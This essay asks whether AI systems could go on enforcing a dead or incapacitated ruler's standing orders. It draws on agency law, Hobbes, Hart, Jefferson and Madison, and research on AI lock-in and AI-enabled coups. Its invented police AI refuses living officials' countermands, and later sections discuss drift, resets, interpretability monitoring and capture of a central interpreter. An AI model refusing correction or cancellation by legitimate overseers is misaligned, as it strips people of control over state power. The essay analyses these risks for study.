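# AI systems carrying out the standing orders of a dead or incapacitated ruler

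## Rulers, standing orders and what death changes

Some of a ruler's orders stay in force for years without anyone repeating them. When the ruler dies, the officials and soldiers who carry out those orders can notice and stop. An AI system doing the same policing, guarding or paperwork might carry on. If it did and nobody alive could change its instructions, part of the state would be running with no living person in charge. No such government exists. Whether one could exist is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about what happens to a ruler's wishes once the ruler can no longer express them.

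In an invented case, the president of a mid-sized country hands the police and the border service to an AI system, which reads camera feeds and social media posts, picks out suspects, dispatches patrols and operates the border gates. The president orders it to arrest anyone who publicly insults the president or the nation, and to stop them from leaving the country. The system must accept changes to its instructions only from the president, who proves identity with a fingerprint and a passphrase. One night in March the president dies of a stroke. The next morning the system still checks every face at the border against its list. The interior minister, who has disliked the policy for years, tells it to release the detainees, and it refuses because the minister is not the president. In June a fifteen-year-old girl posts a joke about the state funeral. It is unclear whether the joke counts as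 an insult to the president, and the only person with the authority to decide is dead.

### Principals, agents and intentions

The president in this story is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf someone or something acts. The police system is the *agent*, meaning whoever or whatever acts for the principal, whether an official, a soldier or a machine. Both terms come from private law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Lawyers use "agent" only for persons, and Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook chapter on agency that a machine or computer program cannot be one. AI developers use the same terms without this restriction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models,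 uses "principals" for the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). The term *AI agent* is narrower and means an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction.

The president's instruction about insults is a *standing order*, which means it applies every time until someone withdraws it. *Incapacity* means that a ruler is alive but can no longer form, communicate or revise decisions.

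Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property *intent alignment*. It concerns motive, not competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. By the same reasoning, a police system could arrest the wrong person and still be aligned with the president.

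That definition depends on what H wants now, and a dead president wants nothing. One could substitute the last wish the president expressed, what the president would want on hearing today's news, or the wording of the order, but these may well give different answers in the case of the girl's joke. Christiano thought "what H wants" was harder to pin down than "trying" even with H alive. He added that if an assistant is too limited to recognise or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. He was writing about very weak assistants, but once H is dead, even a very capable assistant cannot communicate with H. The legal definition also depends on the present. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way.

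### What a living ruler supplies

Most obviously, a dead ruler can no longer change their mind. A living president can drop the policy within hours of reading the news, and in private law a principal can generally revoke an agent's authority just by telling the agent, even if the two had agreed otherwise. Under the president's rule, only the president may change the instructions, so nobody can change them once the president dies.

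A living ruler can also answer questions. In Christiano's account, an aligned assistant decides whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to the person it serves, how confident it already is, and how annoying the interruption would be. Once the ruler has died, the assistant can only guess or hold off.

A living ruler can also correct the system's mistakes. Suppose a system ordered to arrest people who insult the president misreads sarcasm and arrests the president's cousin. The president angrily has the cousin released, and the system learns something about what "insult" was supposed to mean. Without such corrections, the error remains, and it spreads if the system uses its past decisions to guide later ones. An agent or institution's gradual departure from the goal it was first given is called *drift*. In ordinary government, complaints from superiors do much to limit it.

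People and machines respond differently to reward and punishment. An officer obeys partly because the president can promote or imprison officers, and has to reconsider once the president is dead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that no authoritarian state can frighten an AI agent into compliance, because AI agents lack the psychology that threats work on, and that "machine loyalty" will therefore not be loyalty in human terms. It predicts that such regimes will find their systems developing in ways they can neither foresee nor punish. This is a fair reason to doubt that a ruler could get dependable obedience in the first place. But a system that never obeyed out of fear loses no motive when the ruler dies, so the argument is a poor reason to expect obedience to end then. The nearest thing to punishment for an AI system is retraining it or switching it off, and most of the engineers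 who know how to do that will outlive the president.

### When the ruler is alive but cannot act

If the stroke instead leaves the president unconscious, he or she may wake on Friday and want to know who released the detainees. A system built to wait for its principal therefore has a reason to keep to its instructions that it would not have if the president had died.

The other complication is that people start speaking for the patient. The chief of staff reports a nod, the spouse reports a squeeze of the hand, and the doctors disagree about both. In the invented case, someone could simply impersonate the president, because the fingerprint still works while the president is unconscious and somebody in the household probably knows the passphrase.

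Private law also treats death and incapacity differently. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends the agent's authority once the agent has notice of it. Loss of capacity ends that authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that the principal has been adjudicated to lack capacity. A principal can also arrange in writing beforehand for the authority to continue after a loss of capacity, or to begin then. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* recounts that the older Restatement gave incapacity the same effect as death, but only while the incapacity lasted. Lawyers wrote these rules for matters such as bank accounts and house sales, and the rules don't settle questions about police forces.

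The importance of the agent's knowledge does carry over to AI systems. The Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* protects an agent who, not knowing that the principal has died, goes on acting in good faith under a durable power of attorney, which remains valid if the principal is incapacitated. An AI police service is in that position whenever officials control what it learns about the president's health. Stalin's inner circle hid his stroke from the public for days in 1953, and Kim Jong Il's hid his death for days in 2011. Deceiving one program might be easier, although a program that watches every camera in the capital could also be the first to find out.

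### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose the ruling party swears in the vice-president within the hour. The engineers reset the police system to obey the new president, who frees the critics and leaves everything else in place, so the dead ruler's orders last about a day. This is *regime survival*, in which the same ruling group or system stays in power whether or not the dead ruler's orders remain in force.

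Suppose instead that the engineers cannot reset the system, and the arrests continue whatever the new president says. This is *order survival*, in which the ruler's own instructions continue to be carried out. It can happen even if the regime falls. If the party lost power and its enemies formed the next government, the border gates could still turn them back.

Or suppose the president's aides hide the body, press the dead president's finger to the fingerprint reader and send the system new instructions. A citizen couldn't tell this from order survival, because the same warrants would carry the same signature. But here living people are ruling in the president's name, and they can stop whenever they choose.

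The cases differ in who could change the orders tomorrow and have the change take effect. If the new president could cancel the arrests but chooses not to, the new president is governing through an old order, much as a legislature governs through old statutes it declines to repeal. So order survival is the only one of these outcomes that could amount to government with no living principal, and only where nobody living can alter the orders. Even then, it may cover only part of the state, since a successor who has lost control of the police can still set taxes.

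This distinction is easy to miss in historical cases. A dynasty or party that lasts for decades after its founder's death is good evidence that the regime survived, but it may be no evidence that anyone still follows the founder's orders.

### What keeping the orders in force would take

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines whether institutions could pursue fixed goals more or less indefinitely. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It then considers whether an institution could store its goals without loss, stay motivated to pursue them in unforeseen situations, and fend off anyone trying to disrupt it. One of its sample goals is to "always do what some particular group of humans would have wanted". The paper covers mainly what is feasible, with little on what is likely, and considers time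 scales of millions of years for an institution that already dominates the world. A dead president's order about insults is much narrower, and would matter even if it lasted only a month. Carrying out orders on that smaller scale would still require preserving them, applying them to new cases, refusing contrary orders from living people, and maintaining the system that enforces them.

The text of a standing order is easy to preserve because digital text can be copied perfectly and stored in several buildings. But the effect of an order in ordinary language depends on the system that interprets it, and the same sentence may lead to different arrests when given to next year's model. Preserving the order therefore means keeping the old model running or checking that its replacement interprets the order in the same way, and it is not obvious who would do the checking.

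How hard the orders are to apply depends on how the ruler wrote them. Writing from a developer's perspective, Askell and colleagues say that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot but often fail to anticipate every situation, while judgment adapts to new situations but is less predictable. An order to arrest the four thousand people on a list needs almost no judgment and is complete once they are all in prison, abroad or dead. An order to arrest anyone who insults the nation has no end point and needs fresh decisions every day, and its interpretation can drift with each one.

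Order survival differs from mere habit in that the system refuses to let living people cancel the order. The minister will try to countermand the arrests, and so will a court, a successor and an engineer with an administrator's password. If the system yields to any of them, the order lasts only as long as the living tolerate it. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, want Claude not to undermine appropriately sanctioned humans who tell an AI system to stop. A ruler with the president's ambitions would need a system trained differently, or one convinced that no living person was appropriately sanctioned.

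Someone also has to keep the system working. Cameras break, chips fail, software needs patching, and the prisons need cooks. People who want the arrests to end can stop paying the electricity bill instead of giving the system an order it could refuse. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this difficulty by assuming that AI does all the work an institution needs to survive, including repairs.

The four requirements have to be met at the same time, though their importance varies from case to case. Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to make a nuclear strike possible after the leadership's death, had a single act to perform, so there was little need to apply its order to new cases, whereas a police order has to be applied every day. If all four were met for long enough, across enough of the state, the result would be *lock-in*, a condition in which some feature of society has become very unlikely to change.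 A month of arrests that nobody living had authorised would be government by a dead person's instructions, though it would fall well short of lock-in.

### AI in December 2026

AI agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Their ability is usually measured by time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, commonly half the time. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises press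 coverage of the update, gives a time horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the figure doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR is explicit that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI agent can act on its own, so this result does not mean that an agent can run unattended for a week. The original tasks were also mostly self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark. Results are weaker where someone has to judge the outcome. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in their new tests useful, although the best models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it at designing evaluations.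 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Deciding whether a joke about a funeral insults a dead president also takes judgment, so it is closer to these tasks than to debugging.

No state enforces its laws by AI alone. Governments do use AI for mass surveillance and predictive policing, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching people at scale. But enforcement as a whole still moves at the pace of human organisations, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes, so the authorities detect and punish only some offences. AI agents working at superhuman speed could remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies,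 in which machines would replace human enforcers, among the ways power could end up with a single country, company or person. That person is presumably alive, and in *Superintelligence and Law*, too, humans in the authoritarian government remain in control of the AI agents it uses against dissidents.

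## Whether a dead person's orders still bind anyone

Long before anyone could build the invented president's police system, philosophers and lawyers asked why the living should follow instructions from the dead. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although George II and the Parliament that passed it were long gone. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed the case in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a law is an order from someone who no longer exists, it isn't clear whose order the court was enforcing. The same problem arises in most countries, since most still enforce some very old statutes.

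### Hobbes on succession and old laws

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651 after years of civil war, wanted above all to keep governments from collapsing. In chapter 19, he argued that because monarchs and even whole assemblies die, a state needs an "Artificiall Eternity of life", by which he meant a right of succession. Without one, people governed by a single man would fall back into war as soon as he died.

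Hobbes left the choice of successor to the reigning monarch. If the monarch had named nobody, people should follow custom, because a monarch who could have changed a custom with a word, but didn't, presumably wanted it to stand. If there was no custom either, Hobbes presumed that the monarch wanted the monarchy to continue and a child to inherit it. This arrangement preserves the monarchy but doesn't protect the dead monarch's orders, because the heir receives all of the monarch's power, including the power to undo them.

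Hobbes held in chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, that the true author of old laws is the sovereign "by whose authority they now continue to be laws". The *sovereign* is the person or assembly with final authority in a state. If a conqueror leaves a defeated people's laws in place, they become the conqueror's laws, whoever wrote them. Old customs also get their force from the present sovereign's silence rather than their age, because silence is sometimes a sign of consent. On this view, the fortune-teller of 1944 broke a law of the living king and Parliament, who could have repealed the Witchcraft Act and had not.

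### Hart's objection

Hart rejected the theory, which he associated mainly with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that a ruler's orders are law because his subjects habitually obey him. He imagined a king called Rex, whose subjects have this habit. Rex dies and his son, Rex II, gives an order. Nobody has a habit of obeying Rex II yet, so under the theory his first order can't be law until enough people have obeyed him for long enough. Real countries avoid this gap because their people accept a rule, for instance that the eldest son succeeds.

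For Hart, a habit requires only that people behave alike, as when many go to the cinema on Saturday nights. A rule exists only if at least some of them also treat the behaviour as a standard and criticise anyone who departs from it. Unlike a habit of obeying one man, a rule can cover a whole line of kings, including dead and future ones. The same rule that makes the first order of a new king, Rex II, law also keeps the last order of his dead predecessor, Rex I, in force.

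Like Rex's subjects, the president's police system obeys one individual, identified by fingerprint. *Austin on sovereignty*, a set of Pomona College course notes, records two students' suggested fix, that perhaps people obey the office of king rather than the man. The teacher thought this might work but would support Hart's argument. An engineer could make the same fix by having the system obey whoever is president, but the system would then need a rule of succession to work out who that is.

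Hart also responded directly to Hobbes's view that old laws bind because the present sovereign approves of them by staying silent. English courts apply a Victorian statute that nobody has repealed and ignore one that Parliament repealed under Edward VII, yet the present sovereign may have been equally silent about both. A defender of Hobbes could reply that the sovereign is also silent about the repeal, and so approves of it. But then the courts would again need a rule, this time for deciding what the sovereign approves of by staying silent.

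In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart used the term *rule of recognition* for the rule by which officials identify law. The rule exists only as a practice among courts and other officials, who use and accept it, while ordinary citizens may merely comply. Hart thought no one needed to hold an unlimited power of repeal, since some constitutions have no amendment procedure or exempt certain clauses from it. His account of old laws therefore depends on living people accepting the rule that makes them law, rather than on a living person who could repeal them, as Hobbes's does.

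### When nobody can repeal the order

Suppose the new president goes on television to repeal the order about insults, and the arrests continue. Silence can't be taken as consent here, because the president has publicly rejected the order. Hobbes wrote that every binding law gets its authority from whoever has the power to repeal it. If nobody has that power, then by his test the order is no longer law, even though cameras, patrols and locked gates are still used to enforce it.

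A living person might still count as the sovereign. Perhaps a general could bomb the data centre that runs the police system but holds back because the same building runs the hospitals. In a sense, the arrests would then continue with the general's consent. Hobbes's *Of the Liberty of Subjects* gives this view some support, because it counts acts done from fear as voluntary, such as a man throwing his goods into the sea so that the ship won't sink. But the power to destroy the whole system is different from the power to cancel one order. The general's restraint shows a belief that losing the hospitals would be worse than the arrests, which is hardly approval of the arrests.

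The AI system itself could not easily be Hobbes's sovereign either. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he allowed that an overseer could act on behalf of a bridge or a hospital, but he held that inanimate things could not be authors, because they could not give anyone authority. Pagan idols held property through officials who got their authority from the state. An AI agent that can argue with a minister fits awkwardly into the category of inanimate things, but Hobbes would presumably still have asked which living person had authorised it.

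Hobbes also assumed that laws have no power "without a sword in the hands of a man, or men". AI enforcement would make that assumption false, but it would not change his account of when subjects must obey. He thought they owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and owe it to nobody if a monarch dies with no kin and no declared heir. So if the president's country has no sovereign left, its citizens do no wrong by trying to cross the border, though the gates might stop them.

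Under Hart's account, by contrast, an order that nobody can repeal may still be law. The dead president's order is law if judges and police chiefs accept that the president's word still counts. If they all reject it and only the AI police system applies it, the order is still enforced but no longer rests on any human practice. This is the reverse of Hart's example of the White Russian exile who claims property under Tsarist law, which the exile still accepts but nobody enforces.

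Perhaps the system itself could count as an official that accepts the rule. Hart required officials to have a critical attitude, shown in criticism, demands for conformity and words such as "ought", but he did not require them to feel bound. Current AI systems can produce all three signs of that attitude in writing. People disagree about whether any attitude lies behind the words, and Hart was describing human societies.

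### Jefferson, Madison and the nineteen-year limit

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson doubted that the dead could bind anyone, because he held that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. An heir inherits a field only because the society's laws provide for it. Jefferson then calculated how long one generation's decisions could last. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths, he estimated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be gone. Jefferson concluded that every law and constitution expires at that point, and that enforcing one any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He did not discuss sole rulers, but by the same reasoning their orders would expire on the day they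 die.

Jefferson foresaw the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that repeal is difficult because the people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way, so a law can outlast its support. People can overcome those obstacles with enough effort. But if an AI system were built to let no living person repeal a dead ruler's orders, people could stop it only by sabotage or force.

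Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Jefferson had imagined Louis XV borrowing from Genoa so that his generation could eat, drink and be merry, while Madison thought of money borrowed to repel a conquest, which benefits people not yet born. Madison also feared that if laws expired on a schedule, most property rights would expire with them, and people would fight over what replaced them. He preferred to infer tacit assent to old laws wherever nobody openly dissents. Wurman notes in *The Earth Belongs to the Living* that people still often quote Jefferson's letter to argue for a "living" US Constitution, and that Madison's is less well known.

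Madison's reply implies that some of the dead president's orders bind more than others. An order to repay the loan for a dam has some claim on the people who drink the water, because they benefit from the dam. The order about insults brings them no such benefit, and they can hardly be tacitly consenting to it while they protest against it in the street.

### Whether the dead can hold power

A dead president might have no right to obedience and still hold a good deal of power, if power means getting one's way against resistance. For example, AI systems following the president's standing orders could jail a fifteen-year-old for joking about the funeral, even if a minister and the courts objected.

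One objection is that power is something its holder can use or withhold, and the dead president can't pardon the girl, offer the minister a deal or notice that the country has changed. Also, where the living can revoke the power of the dead, it is natural to see that power as granted by the living. A will can pass a house to a nephew only because, as Hart noted in *The Variety of Laws*, legal rules give private people the power to make wills. If a legislature abolished that power, the nephew would get nothing. The same explanation works for the Witchcraft Act, but it fails where the living have no way to revoke the power.

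Or perhaps the president used the power while alive and only the effects came later, as when someone buries a landmine and then dies. On a related point, a Michigan court held in *In re Capuzzi Estate* that a principal's death doesn't undo what the agent had already completed. But a landmine needs no further decision, whereas the police system has to decide in June about a joke that did not exist in March. That decision follows the president's will, but the president isn't making it, which is a reason to describe the case as government with no living principal rather than rule by the dead.

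### How private law handles the gap

Courts have long dealt with smaller versions of this problem, usually over money. The older rule was severe. Gross quotes its logic in *The Law Of Real Estate Brokers*: "There can be no agent where there is no principal." In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, Bridgman had dealt with a man who held a power of attorney from Weber. Bridgman didn't know that Weber had died, but the court still treated the agent's act as void.

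The notice rule in the American Law Institute's modern Restatement is gentler. It protects both the agent and an outsider who deals with the agent until each has notice of the death. Michigan Legislature's *Principal and agent relationship* similarly covers members of the armed forces who die while serving abroad, when news might take a long time to get home. These rules protect people who make an honest mistake, but they give an agent no reason to carry on after learning of the death.

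Under the Restatement, a power given as security can survive the death of the person who gave it if the duty it secures also survives. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell a property if the loan goes unpaid. That power exists for the lender's benefit, so the borrower's death is no reason to end it. A ruler could copy the idea by giving the army the profits from the closed border. But then the generals would keep it closed for their own reasons, and living people would be in charge.

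A durable power of attorney covers incapacity and normally ends at death, when a will takes effect. The will usually names an executor, a living person whose job ends once they have settled the debts and handed out the property.

Trusts can last much longer, because a trustee may hold property on other people's behalf for generations. English judges limited this with the rule against perpetuities. The classic form of the rule voids a future interest in property unless it is certain to vest or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the interest was created. A gift of land "to my first descendant to become prime minister" breaks the rule, since that descendant might take office in three hundred years. Some American states have abolished the rule or greatly extended the period.

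Charitable trusts can generally run for ever, so a trust may outlive its purpose. The doctrine of *cy-près* lets a court redirect the money to something close to what the donor wanted. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery was illegal by the time a Massachusetts court decided the case in 1867, so the court put the money towards educating freed slaves.

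The rule against perpetuities limits how long a dead person's terms can control property, and cy-près lets a court adapt a charitable trust whose original purpose can no longer be carried out. Both depend on a judge whom the trustees will obey. The president's police system obeys no judge, so any time limit or power to adapt would have to be written into its instructions before the president dies.

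### One order, four readings

Suppose the president also told the system to keep the border closed until the epidemic ends. The president gave the order in January, during an outbreak of a new flu, and died in March. By July there is a vaccine, the hospitals are half empty, and doctors expect the flu to return every winter.

On *the words* alone, how long the order lasts depends on what "ends" means. If it means no more cases, the border could stay closed for ever, because the virus now comes and goes like any other flu. If it means an official announcement by the health ministry, the ministry can open the border by making one, which lets living officials decide when the order expires. The words also leave it unclear whether "closed" applies to lorries full of food.

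*The last known intention* brings in other evidence. In a recording of the January cabinet meeting, the president says that the hospitals are full and that the border can reopen once they can cope. On that evidence, the system should have reopened the border in May. But the president wasn't thinking about a vaccine that nobody had yet, and may have told a friend the same evening that the closure was also a handy way to keep foreign journalists out.

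Asking what the ruler would now want means imagining the president alive in July and up to date with the news. That president might have given in to the fruit exporters in April, or found that the closed border was popular and kept it closed. No matter how well AI predicts people's wishes, the answer depends on whom one imagines briefing the president. The Restatement uses this kind of reasoning only to end an agent's authority, which lapses when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. A system built on that model would open the border once it concluded that the president would have done so, but it would not close it again next winter because of another prediction.

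Following *the ruler's deeper values* gives the system the most discretion. If the president cared most about saving citizens' lives, the system might let in vaccine shipments. It might also work out that a closed border saves some lives every winter and never reopen it, or ignore the border and order compulsory vaccination, which the president never mentioned. If the president cared most about staying in office, the president's death leaves the system with no goal to pursue.

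Intent alignment doesn't settle which reading to use. Hobbes warned that freer readings let a crafty interpreter give a law a sense its maker never meant, "by which means the interpreter becomes the legislator". He wanted judges to wait in difficult cases until they had fuller authority, and he thought the sovereign could always resolve them by making new law. With the president dead, the wait would never end. Hobbes's own guesses about a silent monarch's wishes are also a warning. He presumed that the monarch would prefer a son to a daughter because men are "naturally fitter" for labour and danger, which reflects his own views more than those of any particular monarch.

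### Four instructions for the event of death

The president could have avoided some of this guesswork by telling the system in advance what to do on learning of the death.

The simplest instruction is to stop when the ruler dies. This is also the usual default for human agents, although Montana Legislature's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023) makes an exception for agents with their own stake in the matter. Stopping is harder to define for a system that runs prisons, because someone must still release the prisoners or feed them. If the system also guards the border and answers emergency calls, stopping abruptly could cause the collapse that Hobbes feared. Anyone who could kill the president, or fake a convincing report of the death, could also shut down the police.

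Telling the system to obey a successor is a software version of Hobbes's artificial eternity. It keeps a living person in charge who can change any order. But if two generals both claim the presidency, the system has to choose between them, and because it controls the police, its choice may decide who becomes president. The heir also has a motive to hasten the succession. Hobbes saw the same problem with child kings and wanted their guardian to be the person with least to gain from the child's death, which suggests that someone other than the heir should certify the president's death. When a monarch was held captive, Hobbes wanted the existing officials to carry on in the monarch's name. That suits an unconscious president, who might wake up, better than swearing in a permanent replacement.

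A third possibility is for the system to keep following the orders until a fixed date. With a limit of ninety days, the border stays guarded while the country finds a new president. If nobody can change the orders in the meantime, the country has ninety days of partial government with no living principal. The girl is out of prison by the end of that period if expiry also frees people already detained. Jefferson thought a law with a limited term "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Madison worried that as the deadline approached, those who gained from the old law and those who lost by it would have strong reasons to fight. The president could reduce both risks by ordering the system to continue for ninety days or until a successor takes office, whichever comes first.

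Of these instructions, only the one to continue without limit is meant to keep the orders in force permanently. Living people often grant open-ended authority too, but they are still there to revoke it. Under New Hampshire's power of attorney statute, for example, an agent's authority doesn't lapse merely because time has passed, unless the document sets a limit.

In chapter 29 of *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes described how the Athenians tried to prevent a decision from being reopened by making it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. The statesman Solon had people spread the story that he was mad, then dressed and behaved like a madman and put the proposal to the crowd in verse. This could work because his listeners had the power to repeal the ban. If an AI system had been enforcing the ban with orders to ignore the crowd, Solon would have had to persuade the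 system that his poem did not count as a proposal.

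## The argument that AI could keep a ruler's intentions in force

An instruction to continue indefinitely has little effect unless something can keep following it. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old worship gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman tell this story in a footnote to *AGI and Lock-in*, first posted in October 2022, and suggest that Akhenaten might have prevented the reversal if he could have enforced stability. They argue that AI will eventually make such enforcement feasible for a wide variety of goals, good and bad.

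### Storing an intention

Writing preserves words but leaves out most of what the writer thought. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have said about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead. This could be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of the ruler's brain, though nobody can yet make one. It could also be an AI system that had spent a long time going through odd cases with the ruler, such as whether a cartoon or a joke in a private letter counts as an insult, and that held a large record of what the ruler had said and done. They expect new AI systems to reach human level before emulations exist, so they concentrate on AI systems. Whether AI can imitate a particular person that well is a separate, empirical question.

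Either kind of mind is a digital file, and engineers know how to make files last. The simplest form of *error correction* is to keep several copies of each digit and use the majority value. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Calculations also need protection, because an error in one step can carry into the next. The computer therefore runs each part on several pieces of hardware and passes on the most common result. With this protection, a calculation that would otherwise take *w* operations takes a number proportional to *w* log *w*, so the overhead per operation only doubles when the calculation grows from a million operations to a trillion.

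These methods assume that faults occur independently. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a data centre at once, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. For a dead president's orders, deliberate action is the greater danger, since the new president will know roughly which buildings to search.

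### Doing without people

A ruler's order, however well preserved, has no effect until someone carries it out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, including soldiers, civil servants and workers. Any of these people may refuse an order they find outrageous, and the paper describes this reluctance as one of history's main checks on power.

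AI that outperformed human experts, combined with capable robots, could remove the check that soldiers and officials place on a ruler. A head of state could replace soldiers with autonomous weapons and officials with AI systems that put presidential directives first. Strikes would be ineffective if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Eventually the ruler could replace even the allies who helped in the takeover. Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on how living people might seize power, and mention only briefly that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. But after a ruler's death, the ruler's orders usually still depend on soldiers and officials, who then have less reason to obey.

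They do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. In one of their scenarios, a head of state presses for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. While the head of state is alive, that ambiguity could allow illegal orders. After the head of state dies, it could instead weaken the standing orders, because a system that put the law first would follow the constitution's rules on succession and treat the successor as its new principal.

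Even partial automation could matter. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But a few battalions of human soldiers might also be enough to storm the data centre running a dead ruler's AI systems.

If AI systems replaced people, the ruler would also have no human successor. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), as summarized by Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. He described a possible mechanism in a blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. Stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", and after two generations these careerists vastly outnumber the true believers. He also thought China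 was very lucky to get the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping after Mao rather than another fanatic. An AI system that kept the founder's goals would prevent ideological change through either careerists or a chance change of leader.

How much succession matters is still uncertain. Caplan's claim about ideology concerns two communist states. The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Both could be true, since a regime could lose most of its leaders to coups and still change its ideas mainly when a leader dies.

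### An unchanged copy as judge

Finnveden and colleagues don't assume that an AI system's values will stay the same. A system that acts in the world has to learn about it, and if its goals are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, that learning might change them. Error correction can't prevent this, because the hardware is working correctly.

One proposal for settling hard cases is to start a fresh copy of the original AI system, which has had no time to drift, and ask it to judge. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

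In the invented case, the police service might load a copy saved in February to decide about the girl's joke in June. That copy has no information about the girl or the funeral, so it needs a briefing, and the briefing may determine the verdict. "A teenager mocked the president's coffin" and "a fifteen-year-old repeated a joke she had heard at school" could both be accurate. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the case and comment on which summaries are fair. A verdict that changes with the order of the evidence is a sign of a problem. They expect this to remove much of the arbitrariness, but perhaps not all of it.

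The copy also has to learn that the president is dead. In February it took instructions from a living president who could answer questions. The copy's first task as a judge is now to decide whether the order about insults still stands, unless the president settled that in advance.

### One interpreter for the whole system

Starting a panel of fresh judges for every face at the border would be impractical, so systems that learn as they go do most of the work. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that an institution with a complex goal would keep one central interpreter and have the other systems try to do what it wants. This is intent alignment with a program as the principal. The interpreter can answer questions after the president has died. If a camera system is unsure about a cartoon, it can request a ruling, which every border gate then applies. Supervisors can test a system's understanding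 by comparing its predictions of the interpreter's rulings with the actual rulings. None of this checks whether the interpreter has understood the president, and the other systems will carry out any misunderstanding.

The institution limits drift in the systems below the interpreter by resetting and testing them. It can restore a face-checking system to a well-tested version every night, because the work needs little memory. A reset would erase the progress of a system that has spent a year investigating smugglers, so copies with less exposure to the case review its proposals and veto anything dangerous. Other copies test it in simulated crises, such as one in which a minister with convincing papers orders the release of every prisoner.

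Testers can't simulate every situation, so a system could in principle behave well until it received an input they had no way of producing. One example is the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose supervising a system closely whenever it receives such an input, and using tools that interpret its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build human-level AI whose computations such tools could interpret well.

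A central interpreter would also be a target for anyone trying to seize power. Davidson and colleagues discuss whether AI systems should settle ambiguous rules by predicting what an appointed committee would decide, and warn that complete deference might let the committee stage a coup. Courts lack that power today because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed to run the government. If a general replaced the president's interpreter with his own, the police systems would obey it and the general would be in charge, even if the warrants still carried the president's name. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters that settle their disagreements first, which would give the general more interpreters to replace.

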